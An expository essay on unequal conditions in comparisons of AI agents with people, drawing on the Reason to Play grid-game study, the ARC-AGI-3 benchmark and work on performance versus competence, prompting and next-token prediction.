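# Unequal conditions in comparisons of AI agents with humans: prompting, information, memory and action-only evaluation

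## Humans, reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents on one task

Researchers compare people with artificial agents by giving both the same task. The task is often a computer game, because the game can record every move and researchers can write a new one that no player has seen before. Two kinds of artificial agent appear in most of this work. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, changing its weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in response to reward. One such agent reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015, and games have been a standard test for the field since. A language-model agent is a language model, the type of system behind a chatbot, that is repeatedly shown the state of a task and answers with an action.

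One player may score higher than another without being more able, because players seldom do the task under the same conditions. Following a single move shows how much those conditions can differ.

### One move, three players

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a language model's first moves in Zelda, a small grid game inspired by *The Legend of Zelda*. The player's figure has to pick up a key and take it to a door, but the display shows all three as colored objects that look nothing like what they represent. The figure is dark blue, at column 6, row 9 (counting rows from the top), the key is orange, at (17, 4), and the door is green, at (8, 2). No player knows at the start what the colors mean. The controls are the four directions and a general-purpose action button.

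A person playing from this position sees the whole screen of coloured squares at once. She presses the up key, sees the dark-blue square move one cell, and concludes that she controls it. She remembers the key press, what she inferred from it and any lasting lessons, and she carries them to the next move and the next level without any special arrangement. She also brings habits from earlier experience, such as expecting arrow keys to move something. An observer sees only the key press and its timing unless somebody asks what she is thinking. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides a dataset meant to capture that thinking, recorded from people who think aloud while they explore new games. Thinking aloud is difficult in a brain scanner because speaking moves the head and disturbs the recording, so Botos and colleagues recommend a survey straight after the session instead.

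A DDQN (double deep Q-network), a common type of reinforcement-learning agent, receives the same position as an array of numbers. In the version that Botos and colleagues built, the array is a stack of grids, one for each type of object, with a 1 wherever an object of that type stands and a 0 everywhere else. The dark-blue grid therefore holds a single 1, at column 6, row 9. A five-layer neural network turns the array into an estimate for each available action, written Q, of the total future reward that will follow from taking it. The program picks the action with the highest Q, except on some moves, mostly early in training, when it picks at random to explore. An untrained network's estimates are meaningless, so if this agent's first move is "up", that is luck. There is no step between the array and the action at which the agent considers which object it controls.

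Learning comes afterwards. The program stores the state *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next state *s′* in a large buffer, and later draws batches of these records to train on. For each record it shifts the weights so that Q(*s*, *a*) moves closer to the target

*r* + γ · Q₂(*s′*, *a\**),

where *a\** is the action that the network currently rates highest in *s′*, Q₂ is an older copy of the network that supplies the value of that action, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A step across empty floor earns nothing. Early on, then, the target is mostly a guess about a guess, and useful values spread back through the game only once the agent has stumbled on something that pays. That is a large part of why such agents need so much practice.

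When the DDQN chooses a move, it has only the last four or eight frames, depending on the game. Older experience affects the choice only through the agent's weights, because it uses its replay buffer for training and not during play. Some reinforcement-learning agents deliberate in a sense. EfficientZero, a second agent in the same study, learns a model that predicts the next state and the reward, and before each move it uses this model to search through sequences of possible moves. The search is numerical and doesn't produce an argument that a person could read.

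A language model cannot look at a screen of squares or press a key by itself, so it plays through a harness, the software that formats observations, passes on actions, and determines what is remembered and which tools are available. For Zelda, the harness turned the state into text that gave each object's colour and position, the score, and what the player was carrying. The model in this run was DeepSeek V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its instructions listed only the possible actions and the reply format. It produced a reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working out its answer, of 12,115 characters, mostly about which object it might control ("Possibly we are the agent?"). The trace considered whether the player's figure was green, then whether it was dark blue, and ended with the action "up". The harness passed that word to the game, which advanced one step and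 returned a new observation with dark blue at (6, 8). In the next trace, the model compared dark blue's two positions and concluded that this was the figure it controlled.

The language model could make that comparison only because the harness had kept the earlier exchange in the context window, the text the model can read when it produces its next output. The move did not change the model's weights. Unless the harness stores something elsewhere, the context window is the model's only record of the earlier game, and anything it learns about the rules must come from that text. If the window is cleared, the model has to work out again which object it controls, whereas a trained DDQN that loses its recent frames loses only a moment's context, because its skill at the game is stored in its weights.

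A language model works things out in its reasoning trace, which can also serve as memory, but only if it is kept. A harness may copy the trace into the context for later turns, as happened here, or discard it after each move, whereas a person has no equivalent setting. Some companies hide their models' traces altogether.

### Two running examples

*Reason to Play* includes all of these players on the same games. The human recordings come from *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023), by Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, a study of how the brain represents the rules of a game while a person is learning it. Thirty-two adults aged 19 to 36 each learned six games of nine levels while in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Everyone played five of the same games: Zelda, Bait (push boxes into holes to reach a key and a door),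 Chase (catch birds that flee), Helper (get food to other creatures) and Lemmings (dig tunnels that lead walking creatures to safety). The sixth game differed between the first eleven participants and the other twenty-one. Later levels introduced new objects and rules so that participants always had more to learn.

The games showed coloured squares with abstract symbols, and the experimenters told participants that neither colour nor symbol gave any clue to the rules. Each level lasted sixty seconds. If a player won or died early, the same level restarted at once. The next level began when the minute ended, whatever the result. Each person played for 54 minutes in total.

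Botos and colleagues compared these recordings with eight reasoning models, language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Five are from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. The harness gave the models one observation per turn and kept the whole conversation in the context window. For the main comparison, the prompt described grid games in general terms and offered hints about discovering rules, and the harness copied each reasoning trace into the conversation. The researchers also ran an action-only condition, in which they switched off the models' reasoning mode. In this condition, the models output only an action, and their context held past observations and actions but no reasoning.

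The DDQN and EfficientZero trained on the games themselves. The DDQN was allowed up to 100,000 weight updates per level, and EfficientZero first went through three simplified warm-up levels that the researchers designed for each game. The last competitor is a different type of agent called EMPA (the Explore–Model–Plan Agent). It uses Bayesian inference to update the probability of each possible set of rules as it observes how objects interact, and it plans by simulating moves under the rules it has inferred. It starts with the vocabulary in which the games' rules are written and a simulator that can run those rules.

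The study also tested whether the models' internal activity predicts the participants' brain activity. For this part, the researchers fed the models the situations each participant had encountered, instead of having the models play, and recorded the activity inside the network.

The second example is a public benchmark designed to measure machines against people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills. It presents 135 original puzzle games, 25 of them public and the rest held back for testing. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours and has at least six levels, the first deliberately easy. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games are turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts. Players get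 no instructions and have to work out both what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The benchmark's human data come from a testing centre in San Francisco. Members of the public received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, were asked to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game qualified only if at least two people independently finished every level the first time they played it. The foundation scores an AI system by how many actions it needs on each level relative to these first-time players. Reasoning steps and tool calls do not count as actions.

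The short prompt given to a language model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then tells the model to reply with its next action and says that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI systems got the same prompt and the same list of actions, and neither learned that the games belonged to an ARC test. The foundation concludes that neither side had an informational advantage.

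Even if that is right about the information, people and agents receive the games in very different formats. A person sees a coloured picture and presses an arrow key or clicks with a mouse. ARC Prize Foundation's *Game Schema* specifies that an agent gets the frame as structured data containing up to 4,096 whole numbers between 0 and 15, one for each cell, with position (0, 0) at the top left. The agent sends the command ACTION1 instead of pressing the up arrow. If the agent is a language model, the harness has to find that command in a written reply. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes a harness that accepts either free text containing the name of an available action or a small structured message with exactly one action. If the structured message is malformed, the harness tries again.

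ARC Prize Foundation now uses two harnesses. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, defines a Standard harness, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which can preserve hidden reasoning between turns and condense a conversation that is about to outgrow the context window. The foundation has also tried a model in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the foundation treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

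StochasticGoose, a reinforcement-learning agent, won a 2025 preview competition on these games. Its neural network learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and the agent chose those actions.

### What a confound is

A confound is a difference between the conditions of two groups, other than the one under study, that could produce the difference in their results. The time limit in *Reason to Play* is a small example. People had sixty seconds on a level and then moved on, whether or not they had won. Models had no time limit and stayed on a level until they had won twice in a row or used up their budget of steps. If a model wins a level that a person failed, the model may have understood the rules better, or the person may have been two moves from winning when time ran out, and the result looks the same in both cases.

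Botos and colleagues say that the fixed minute introduced confounds into the human data. To match the models' rule, they exclude each person's data after the first level that the person did not win twice in a row. This holds both groups to the same standard for moving on, but it cannot correct for the time that people lacked.

Conditions other than time can also differ. One player may have read more instructions than another. One may receive the game state as a screen image, and another as text, a list of coordinates or a grid of numbers. A harness may keep a long record of past play or discard most of it, and it may let a model reason before each move or allow it to output only an action. Players also have different experience. A person may have played video games since childhood, a language model may have trained on much of the internet, and a reinforcement-learning agent may have had 100,000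 weight updates on the level being tested. The score may count a player's moves but not the thinking, time and money spent on them.

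## What makes a comparison between people and machines fair

When a language model scores below people on a game, the usual reading of the result rests on three premises:

1. The person and the model did the same task.
2. The model scored lower.
3. Nothing else differed that could explain the gap.

On this reading, a model that scores lower than a person lacks the ability that the task measures. The same argument applies to the person when the person scores lower.

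Most experiments establish the scores well enough, but their claim that nothing else differed is weaker. Sometimes the conditions differ openly, as in *Reason to Play*, where a sixty-second limit applied only to people. But identical conditions can also disadvantage one player more than the other. For example, a rule that everyone must press keys would be harder for a language model without a harness to follow.

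### Performance and competence

Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is what a person or system does with it on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. Someone who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected the distinction, and illustrated it with infants. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When experimenters showed infants objects floating in mid-air, the infants stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

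*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without referring to what a machine "knows", since that is itself disputed. Performance is how closely behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Disputes about fairness are largely about what "ideal conditions" may include.

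An extra task demand is something a test requires that is unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such demands matter. Their grammar test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, a prompt showed the model both sentences and told it to reply "1" or "2" to pick the more correct one. The other version asked no question. A language model assigns a probability to any string of text, so Hu and Frank checked which sentence got the higher probability. Both versions require the same knowledge of grammar, but the prompt also requires the model to interpret a question and match a sentence to a number.

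Hu and Frank ran contrasts of this kind on 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They covered grammar, word prediction, analogies, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The more demanding version generally produced lower scores, and smaller models tended to lose more. The link with size was statistically significant for everything except the puzzles, though only barely for grammar (p = 0.046). These were base models, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions, and a current model probably loses very little when it has to reply "1" or "2". But even with newer systems, the same demand can hide an ability in one test-taker and not in another, so their ranking can depend on how the test collects answers.

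Removing an extra demand does not necessarily make a test more lenient. Hu and Frank use arithmetic as an example. Bigger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas rewriting the sums as word problems adds the extra demand of reading.

### Three standards of fairness

People use "fair" for at least three standards, and the timed levels of *Reason to Play* show how they come apart.

Under a standard of identical procedure, every player gets the same instructions, inputs and limits, so the model would also have sixty seconds per level. The result would show who scores higher under those rules. But how much a model can do in a minute depends on the hardware that runs it, and a model that writes 12,000 characters before its first move might make only a few moves before time ran out. We would learn very little from its low score about whether it could work out the game.

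Equivalent opportunity is the standard to use when testing whether players differ in ability. Experimenters adjust the procedure until each player has a comparable chance to show what it can do, perhaps by removing the time limit for everyone. The details may differ between players, and sometimes must. Firestone points out that researchers who study how different species learn from rewards give rodents water, children stickers and adults money, because giving a rat money would not test the same process. The drawback is that deciding when two opportunities are equivalent takes judgment, and people can reasonably disagree.

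A third approach gives each player its best conditions. The person practises for days and takes notes, and the model gets the most favourable harness anyone can build, with code tools and a long memory. This comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether a person or a model should do a job, and to a regulator worried about what a model could do at its most capable. It is a poor way to find out why one side won, because the score depends on both the player and the equipment. The dispute over which harness to use for ARC-AGI-3 is partly about which of these approaches the benchmark should take.

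Readers can easily use a result obtained under one standard of fairness to answer a question about another. For instance, ARC Prize Foundation's argument that neither side had an informational advantage supports the claim that people and machines followed identical procedures, but it doesn't show whether they had equivalent opportunities.

### From animal minds to machines

The idea of equivalent opportunity has a longer history in research on animals. Firestone takes the phrase "species-fair" from *Species of Mind* (1997), by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, and uses it for comparisons that accommodate each creature's limits so that success does not depend on them. Researchers have not always made comparisons this way. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) draws on the primatologist Christophe Boesch to describe comparisons in which children sat on a familiar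 caregiver's lap and dealt with members of their own species, while chimpanzees faced human strangers through Plexiglas. If the children scored higher, the cause could be a difference in intelligence or in comfort.

Firestone collects cases from machine vision in which a similar adjustment changed the conclusion. Image classifiers can mistake a cat for a dog after alterations too small for a person to notice. Some researchers took this as evidence of a profound difference in how people and machines process images, although a digital file contains detail that the human eye doesn't transmit. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of the classifiers and looked for alterations that still caused mistakes. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly called them dogs.

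In another case the experimenters restricted the people. A classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot describe a pattern of visual noise as "grey bars on a swirl", and the label it picks, "crossword puzzle", looks absurd. When Firestone and a colleague, Zhou, had people choose between labels from the same list, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. These cases show that a difference which looks deep can come from the set-up, but not how often it does, since Firestone chose most of them because the adjustment had worked.

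Unequal conditions persist partly because people find them hard to notice. Buckner calls one cause "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. People imagine a skilled person on a good day and forget how much human performance depends on familiar surroundings. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies this to grammar. A critic may demand near-perfect accuracy before crediting a neural network with grammatical competence, while dismissing people's errors as slips. A consistent critic would either make allowances for both or count the errors of both under matched conditions.

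Millière and Rathkopf describe two further biases. "Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a model's failure on a test always means it lacks the ability. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a model's success because the model didn't reach it the way a human would. In their example, a model that has memorised a table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a model that has learned a general method can, even if no person would add that way. By the same reasoning, EfficientZero's numerical search should count as planning if it works across new situations.

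Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a place to start looking, but they refuse to make resemblance to people part of the definition of an ability, because that would settle whether a model has the ability before anyone ran an experiment. This seems to answer the objection that people are the natural yardstick because human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking in language and language models learned from human text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the bias of requiring resemblance to people with the opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, which is reading human traits into a model's output too easily, and a researcher who works hard to avoid one can slide into the other.

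### Enough information to be wrong

Whether people and machines had an equivalent opportunity is mostly a matter of judgement, but one part of it has an exact test. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to identify the best decision. The paper's test is whether an ideal reasoner, who takes in everything provided and makes no mistakes, could have identified it.

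In formal terms, there is an uncertain state *θ*, such as whether a flight will be late. The participant sees a signal *v*, such as a forecast, and picks an action *a*. A scoring rule *S*(*a*, *θ*) sets the payoff, and *π*(*v*, *θ*) is the probability that a given signal and state occur together. After seeing *v*, the ideal reasoner believes each state with probability

*q*(*θ*) = *π*(*v*, *θ*) / Σ *π*(*v*, *θ′*),

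where the sum runs over all possible states *θ′*. The best decision is the action with the highest expected score,

Σ *q*(*θ*) · *S*(*a*, *θ*),

summed over the states *θ*.

The participant therefore needs to know how signals relate to states and how the experimenters will score the answer, because the best choice can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the chance of a delay is 40%. Under one scoring rule that Hullman and colleagues use, booking the flight scores 0.5 if it is on time and −1 if it is late, while declining scores −0.5 if it is on time and 0.8 if it is late. The expected score is −0.1 for booking and 0.02 for declining, so a good decision-maker declines. Under another of their rules, either mistake scores −0.5 and a correct choice scores 0. The expected score is then −0.2 for booking and −0.3 for declining, so the same person with the same forecast should book.

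Hullman and colleagues applied this test to 46 experiments, published from 2018 to 2021, on how people make decisions with help from AI. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition and three more did so in some conditions, a total of 10, or 26%. Four did not report enough detail to tell, and the other 25 failed. The paper puts the share that fell short at over 70% "at best", but that figure counts the four unclear cases as failures. If all four passed, the share is 25 of 39, or 64%. Two members of the team divided the coding between them and discussed the difficult cases, so many studies probably had a single coder. A few studies could therefore be in the wrong group, but correcting a few would not make the result good.

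Researchers can still learn something from a comparison that fails the test. If people with AI advice were more accurate than people without it in a properly randomised experiment, the result shows that the advice helped, but not that the people without it decided badly.

The audit covered only human participants, but its test applies equally to machines. At the start of the Zelda game, no player can know which object it controls, so no first move can be a mistake. Later moves can be judged only against what the player has seen by then. Similarly, if a benchmark counts moves, a player can be called wasteful only if it knew that moves counted. Sufficient information is necessary for a fair comparison but doesn't guarantee one, because a player may have all the information it needs and still have to answer through an awkward interface.

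### Guessing the next word

In one well-known comparison, the people had the awkward interface. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text, which is how the models learn. Sixty people guessed each next token in random passages from the web and saw the right answer after every guess. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 56%, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every person.

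The participants had not studied how the models split words into tokens. The website stopped them from entering invalid tokens, but they still had to guess word fragments that readers don't ordinarily think about. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from removing the fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict unusually well.

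Picking a single token is also not quite what models train to do. They assign a probability to every token, and the standard measure of this is perplexity, 2^*L*, where *L* is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options. Since nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities per word, a second game showed people two candidate tokens and collected the odds between them. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is how many times likelier a person considers *x* than the true token *y*, then the person's probability for *y* is

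1 / Σ *r*(*x*, *y*),

summed over every possible token *x*. The researchers estimated this sum from a small sample, on the assumption that all the participants shared the same beliefs.

People also did worse than the models in this game, but players could enter only eleven values, from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Perplexity also gets much worse when a player is confident and wrong. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that the result probably reflects, in part, how bad people are at stating calibrated probabilities, which is a different skill from predicting words. They also rounded the models' probabilities to the same eleven values, and the models still did better.

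The models, then, clearly won under an identical procedure. It is harder to tell from these games whether people would also lose if given an equivalent opportunity. Reading times, which involve no guessing game, provide better evidence. People read predictable words faster, so their reading speed indirectly shows what they expected. Oh and Linzen (2026) review such studies in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* and conclude that current models predict upcoming words much better than readers do. They attribute this to near-perfect memory for the text so far and to vast training data (up to 15 trillion words for one model, compared with at most 100 million for a typical English-speaking child by age 12). The 2022 study's conclusion therefore looks right, although its games probably exaggerated the gap.

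*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models' greater general knowledge may confound comparisons with people. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the comparison. Knowing where Elvis Presley was born is part of being good at predicting text, but it is a confound if the comparison is meant to show who reasons better from the same passage.

### Whether any failure can count

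These accommodations face a serious objection. If a defender can always blame a failure on some extra demand and loosen the test, then no failure counts against anyone, and saying that a system "has the ability" no longer rules anything out. Buckner notices the reverse trick among critics of AI, who can tighten their definition of "real" or "genuine" learning after each success.

The objection came up in the comments on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the forum post that became the 2022 paper. One commenter argued that the game came nowhere near testing people's real ability to predict language, which the brain uses all the time without anyone typing guesses into a website. Another called this a "fully general counterargument" to comparing people with AI at all. This commenter argued that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, would also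 have struggled if it had to look at the board and move the stones with a robot body, yet few would deny that it is superhuman at Go. The reply was that human Go players have had years of practice at turning their ability into moves, whereas the token guessers were beginners.

The objection does not succeed in general because that answer can be tested. Blaming an extra demand for a low score is a causal claim, and if it is true, removing the demand should raise the score. A commenter proposed having people practise for days and plotting their accuracy against practice time. There is already a little evidence of this kind. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, stayed between 26% and 32% accuracy. Five hours is far less than years of practice, but the result somewhat weakens the claim that people score low because they lack practice.

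Sometimes a failure remains even after researchers remove the demand that might have caused it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, and their vocal tracts could be the reason, so a research team raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a parallel case for machines, in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Limited visual acuity could not explain the failure, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably real for networks of that design, but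 allows that a more accommodating test might change that conclusion. As with most negative findings in science, ruling out other explanations can only make an inability more probable.

There also has to be a limit on which task demands experimenters may remove. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as extra only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. People can disagree about the second condition. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models got worse at letter analogies when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If counting is a separate skill, a model's performance should recover when it is allowed to use such a tool.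 If it doesn't, Lewis and Mitchell have the better explanation.

In the Zelda game, it is easier to tell which kinds of help are fair. Turning the screen into text removes a demand unrelated to discovering rules. Telling the model that it controls the dark-blue square would give away part of the answer, because working that out is one of the things the game tests.

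## Differences in what each player is told

Every experimenter chooses how much to explain before play begins, and telling a model which square it controls is an extreme case of that choice. Unequal prompting is a difference between players in the instructions, examples, practice or goals they receive. These need not come from a written prompt. A person can learn what an experimenter wants from a practice round or a payment scheme, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns its goal from the reward alone.

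Differences in what each player is told are easy to miss when the agent's goal is set in code. Botos and colleagues found seven errors in the DDQN program from the original brain study by Tomov and colleagues. The program limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 5 counted the same as a reward of 1, although the human players could see the full score. The agent also chose between only two of its six actions when it explored at random. In effect, the people had more information than the agent about both the goal and the controls. Botos and colleagues corrected these errors before running their own comparison.

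### Three prompts for the same games

Botos and colleagues wrote instructions for the language models at three levels. The minimal prompt lists the available actions and gives the reply format. The elaborate prompt adds a general description of how grid games work and hints about discovering rules. The oracle prompt also includes the true rules of the game. For example, a model with the oracle prompt is told that the orange square is a key, so it only has to plan a route to the key and then to the door. Comparing the levels could therefore separate trouble finding the rules from trouble using them.

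All the results on play in the main part of *Reason to Play* come from the elaborate prompt. Botos and colleagues refer readers to the supplement for comparisons between prompt levels, but there they report only that changing the prompt made little difference to how well a model's internal activity predicted brain activity, across three Qwen models and 21 participants. The paper does not report how the prompt level affects play, which readers need to know to judge its main comparison.

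The brain result can't show whether a hint about how to explore would change how a model plays. That analysis recorded each model's internal state before the model had produced any output, and the models were not playing. A hint could leave this state almost unchanged and still alter what the model does over the next fifty moves.

One run suggests that models can manage without the hints. The Zelda run in which DeepSeek V3.2 worked out that it was the dark-blue square used the minimal prompt. By step 33 the model had won the first level and inferred that the aim was probably to pick up the orange object and take it to the green one. Later it walked onto a gold object, died, and considered whether gold might be an enemy. But Botos and colleagues selected this single run as an illustration, and people solved 93% of the game's levels, so the run is weak evidence of how much the hints help on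 harder games.

### What the human players heard

Botos and colleagues report that the participants in the scanner knew that colours and symbols gave no clue to the rules and that playing well would earn a bonus. They also say that the information about objects their harness gives the models matches exactly what the participants could see. That claim covers the state of the game but not the instructions.

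A fuller record exists for *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021), the earlier study that introduced EMPA and supplied the games. In it, 300 people each played six games from a set of 90. Before play, the experimenters told participants that the controls were the arrow keys and the space bar, and advised them to work out each game's rules if they wanted to do well. Participants also learned that each game had several levels and that they had to complete one to reach the next. Those who got stuck could restart the level or, after several minutes without progress, forfeit the rest of the game and its bonus.

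These instructions fall between the minimal and elaborate prompts. Unlike the minimal prompt, they give the player the goal of figuring out the game, but they don't describe how grid games work. The scanner study shares four authors with the earlier one, so its participants probably heard something similar. If they did, the language models in the main comparison had more explicit help than the people.

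It's harder to say whether the help gave the models an advantage. The elaborate prompt may only put into words what people already know from years of playing games, for instance that some objects are dangerous and others can be collected. Leaving that out would then handicap the model. But language models have read a great deal about video games and may not need reminding, in which case the hints might be doing something else, such as suggesting a method of exploration that a person would have to think of unaided. Results for the minimal prompt would help a lot in settling this. The mismatch would hardly matter if scores barely changed without the hints, but if they fell sharply, we would still have to work out what the hints had supplied.

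People also benefit from explanations. Tsividis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned video games more efficiently by reading instructions or watching an experienced player than by playing on their own. The participants in *Reason to Play* had little explained to them, so their scores might have been higher if they had read the elaborate prompt too.

### The ARC-AGI-3 prompt

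ARC Prize Foundation avoided having to choose hints by giving none to either side. In the prompt, it told the models only that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and how to reply.

ARC Prize Foundation says that people received the same "system prompt", with the term in quotation marks. The term is unavoidably somewhat loose here, because the prompt's sentence about replies carrying over to the next turn does not apply to someone pressing keys. According to the ARC Prize Foundation paper on the benchmark, testers gave participants no task-specific instructions and asked them to solve the games to the best of their ability.

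The claim of identical information holds up well for the rules of the games, since neither side learned them in advance. But the participants also learned from the session itself, because each person played several games in 90 minutes. After the first one or two, an attentive player would know that the opening level is easy and that later levels build on it. The models' prompt contains nothing about how the games are organised. This small amount of practice probably matters most to someone who might otherwise give up early.

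### Payment as an instruction

Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 tests earned $5 for each game they solved. Solving a game meant finishing every level, so the payment gave them a more specific aim than "win". It also made their time valuable, because half an hour spent on one game left less time to earn money from others.

A few participants seem to have drawn that conclusion. They moved quickly through the games, often abandoning difficult ones to attempt more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions from the analysis because they appeared to have misinterpreted the incentive. It isn't obvious that they had, since dropping the hard games is a reasonable way to earn more if a solved game earns $5 and quitting carries no penalty. These participants missed that the testers wanted a serious attempt at every game, which the payment scheme didn't convey.

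The foundation describes no similar exclusion for a model that takes its instructions in an unintended way. The exclusion probably has little effect on the human baseline, since a level's action count includes only people who finish that level. It could have a larger effect on the share of people who solve a game, because the excluded players would have added failures.

A bigger omission from the prompt is that the score depends on the number of actions. The prompt also leaves out that the foundation, under the rules in its April 2026 paper, stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation's accounts of the human sessions don't suggest that participants knew their actions were being counted either, so the two sides look equally uninformed about this.

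Leaving the same information out of both sets of instructions may still affect people and models differently. A wasted key press takes a person a little effort and some time that could go towards earning the next $5, while nothing in the prompt gives a model a reason to use fewer actions. Some participants reset levels after finding the solution so they could complete them more efficiently, which suggests that they saw efficiency as part of playing well. A model might make the same assumption, but it might also take "your goal is to win" literally and not limit how many actions it tries.

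The foundation can reasonably reply that ARC-AGI-3 withholds the goal on purpose, because working out what to aim for is one of the abilities it tests. This justifies hiding how a game is won. It is a weaker justification for hiding how the foundation scores players, because they can discover the winning condition by playing but not the scoring rule. By the test from Hullman and colleagues, a model that takes three times as many moves as a person to win therefore didn't economise, but we can't yet say that it was unable to. The foundation could check this by adding one sentence about actions to the prompt and running the same models again.

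*Reason to Play* has a similar gap between what people earned money for and what the researchers measured. The participants' bonus depended on their highest winning score on a randomly selected level. Botos and colleagues compare players mainly by how many steps they needed for a first win and how far they got through the levels. These goals can conflict. In Lemmings, for example, every use of the shovel deducts a few points, so a player who wants a high score might accept a longer solution that needs less digging.

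The bonus may also help explain why people repeated a win in fewer steps than the language models did. After winning a level once, people needed a median of 32 steps for each further win, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Botos and colleagues attribute most of this gap to perseveration. On a second attempt, a model often repeated the exact route that had worked before, even when its reasoning trace contained a shorter one. But people were playing for a bonus and against a sixty-second clock, and Botos and colleagues describe no instruction asking the models to look for shorter routes. Part of the gap could therefore come from the two sides having different goals. That can't explain all of it, though, because the DeepSeek models hardly repeated routes this way under the same prompt.

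### Giving people the models' prompts

One way to find out whether a prompt is a fair test is to give it to people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* to check a conclusion that two of them had reached a year earlier. Webson and Pavlick had found that language models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones, and had taken this as a reason to doubt that models understood instructions the way people do. They had assumed, without testing it, that people would do badly with the irrelevant or misleading instructions.

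The task was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one item, the first sentence explained that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second read "A Female rabbit is called a buck?" A misleading instruction between them asked whether the two had lots of similar words. The correct answer to that question is yes, but the correct answer to the inference task is no. Webson and colleagues chose all the misleading items to have opposite answers on the two tasks, so a single reply showed which task the reader was doing.

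The researchers collected 597 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and excluded 93 participants who had finished suspiciously fast. Each participant saw one test item, with no feedback, and answered four other questions only afterwards, so that participants couldn't infer what the researchers wanted from anything earlier in the session. The researchers gave the same items to four models, T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

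When the instructions were misleading, people followed them and so scored badly on inference. The models tended to do the inference task anyway, although GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did. Results varied a lot from prompt to prompt. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people scored 0 on inference, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, and T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1.

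Irrelevant instructions gave a different result. One prompt placed a remark about Middle English inflections between the two sentences. People still did the inference task, with 79% accuracy, and the models scored between 67% and 83%. People apparently treated inference as the default task when the instructions didn't help.

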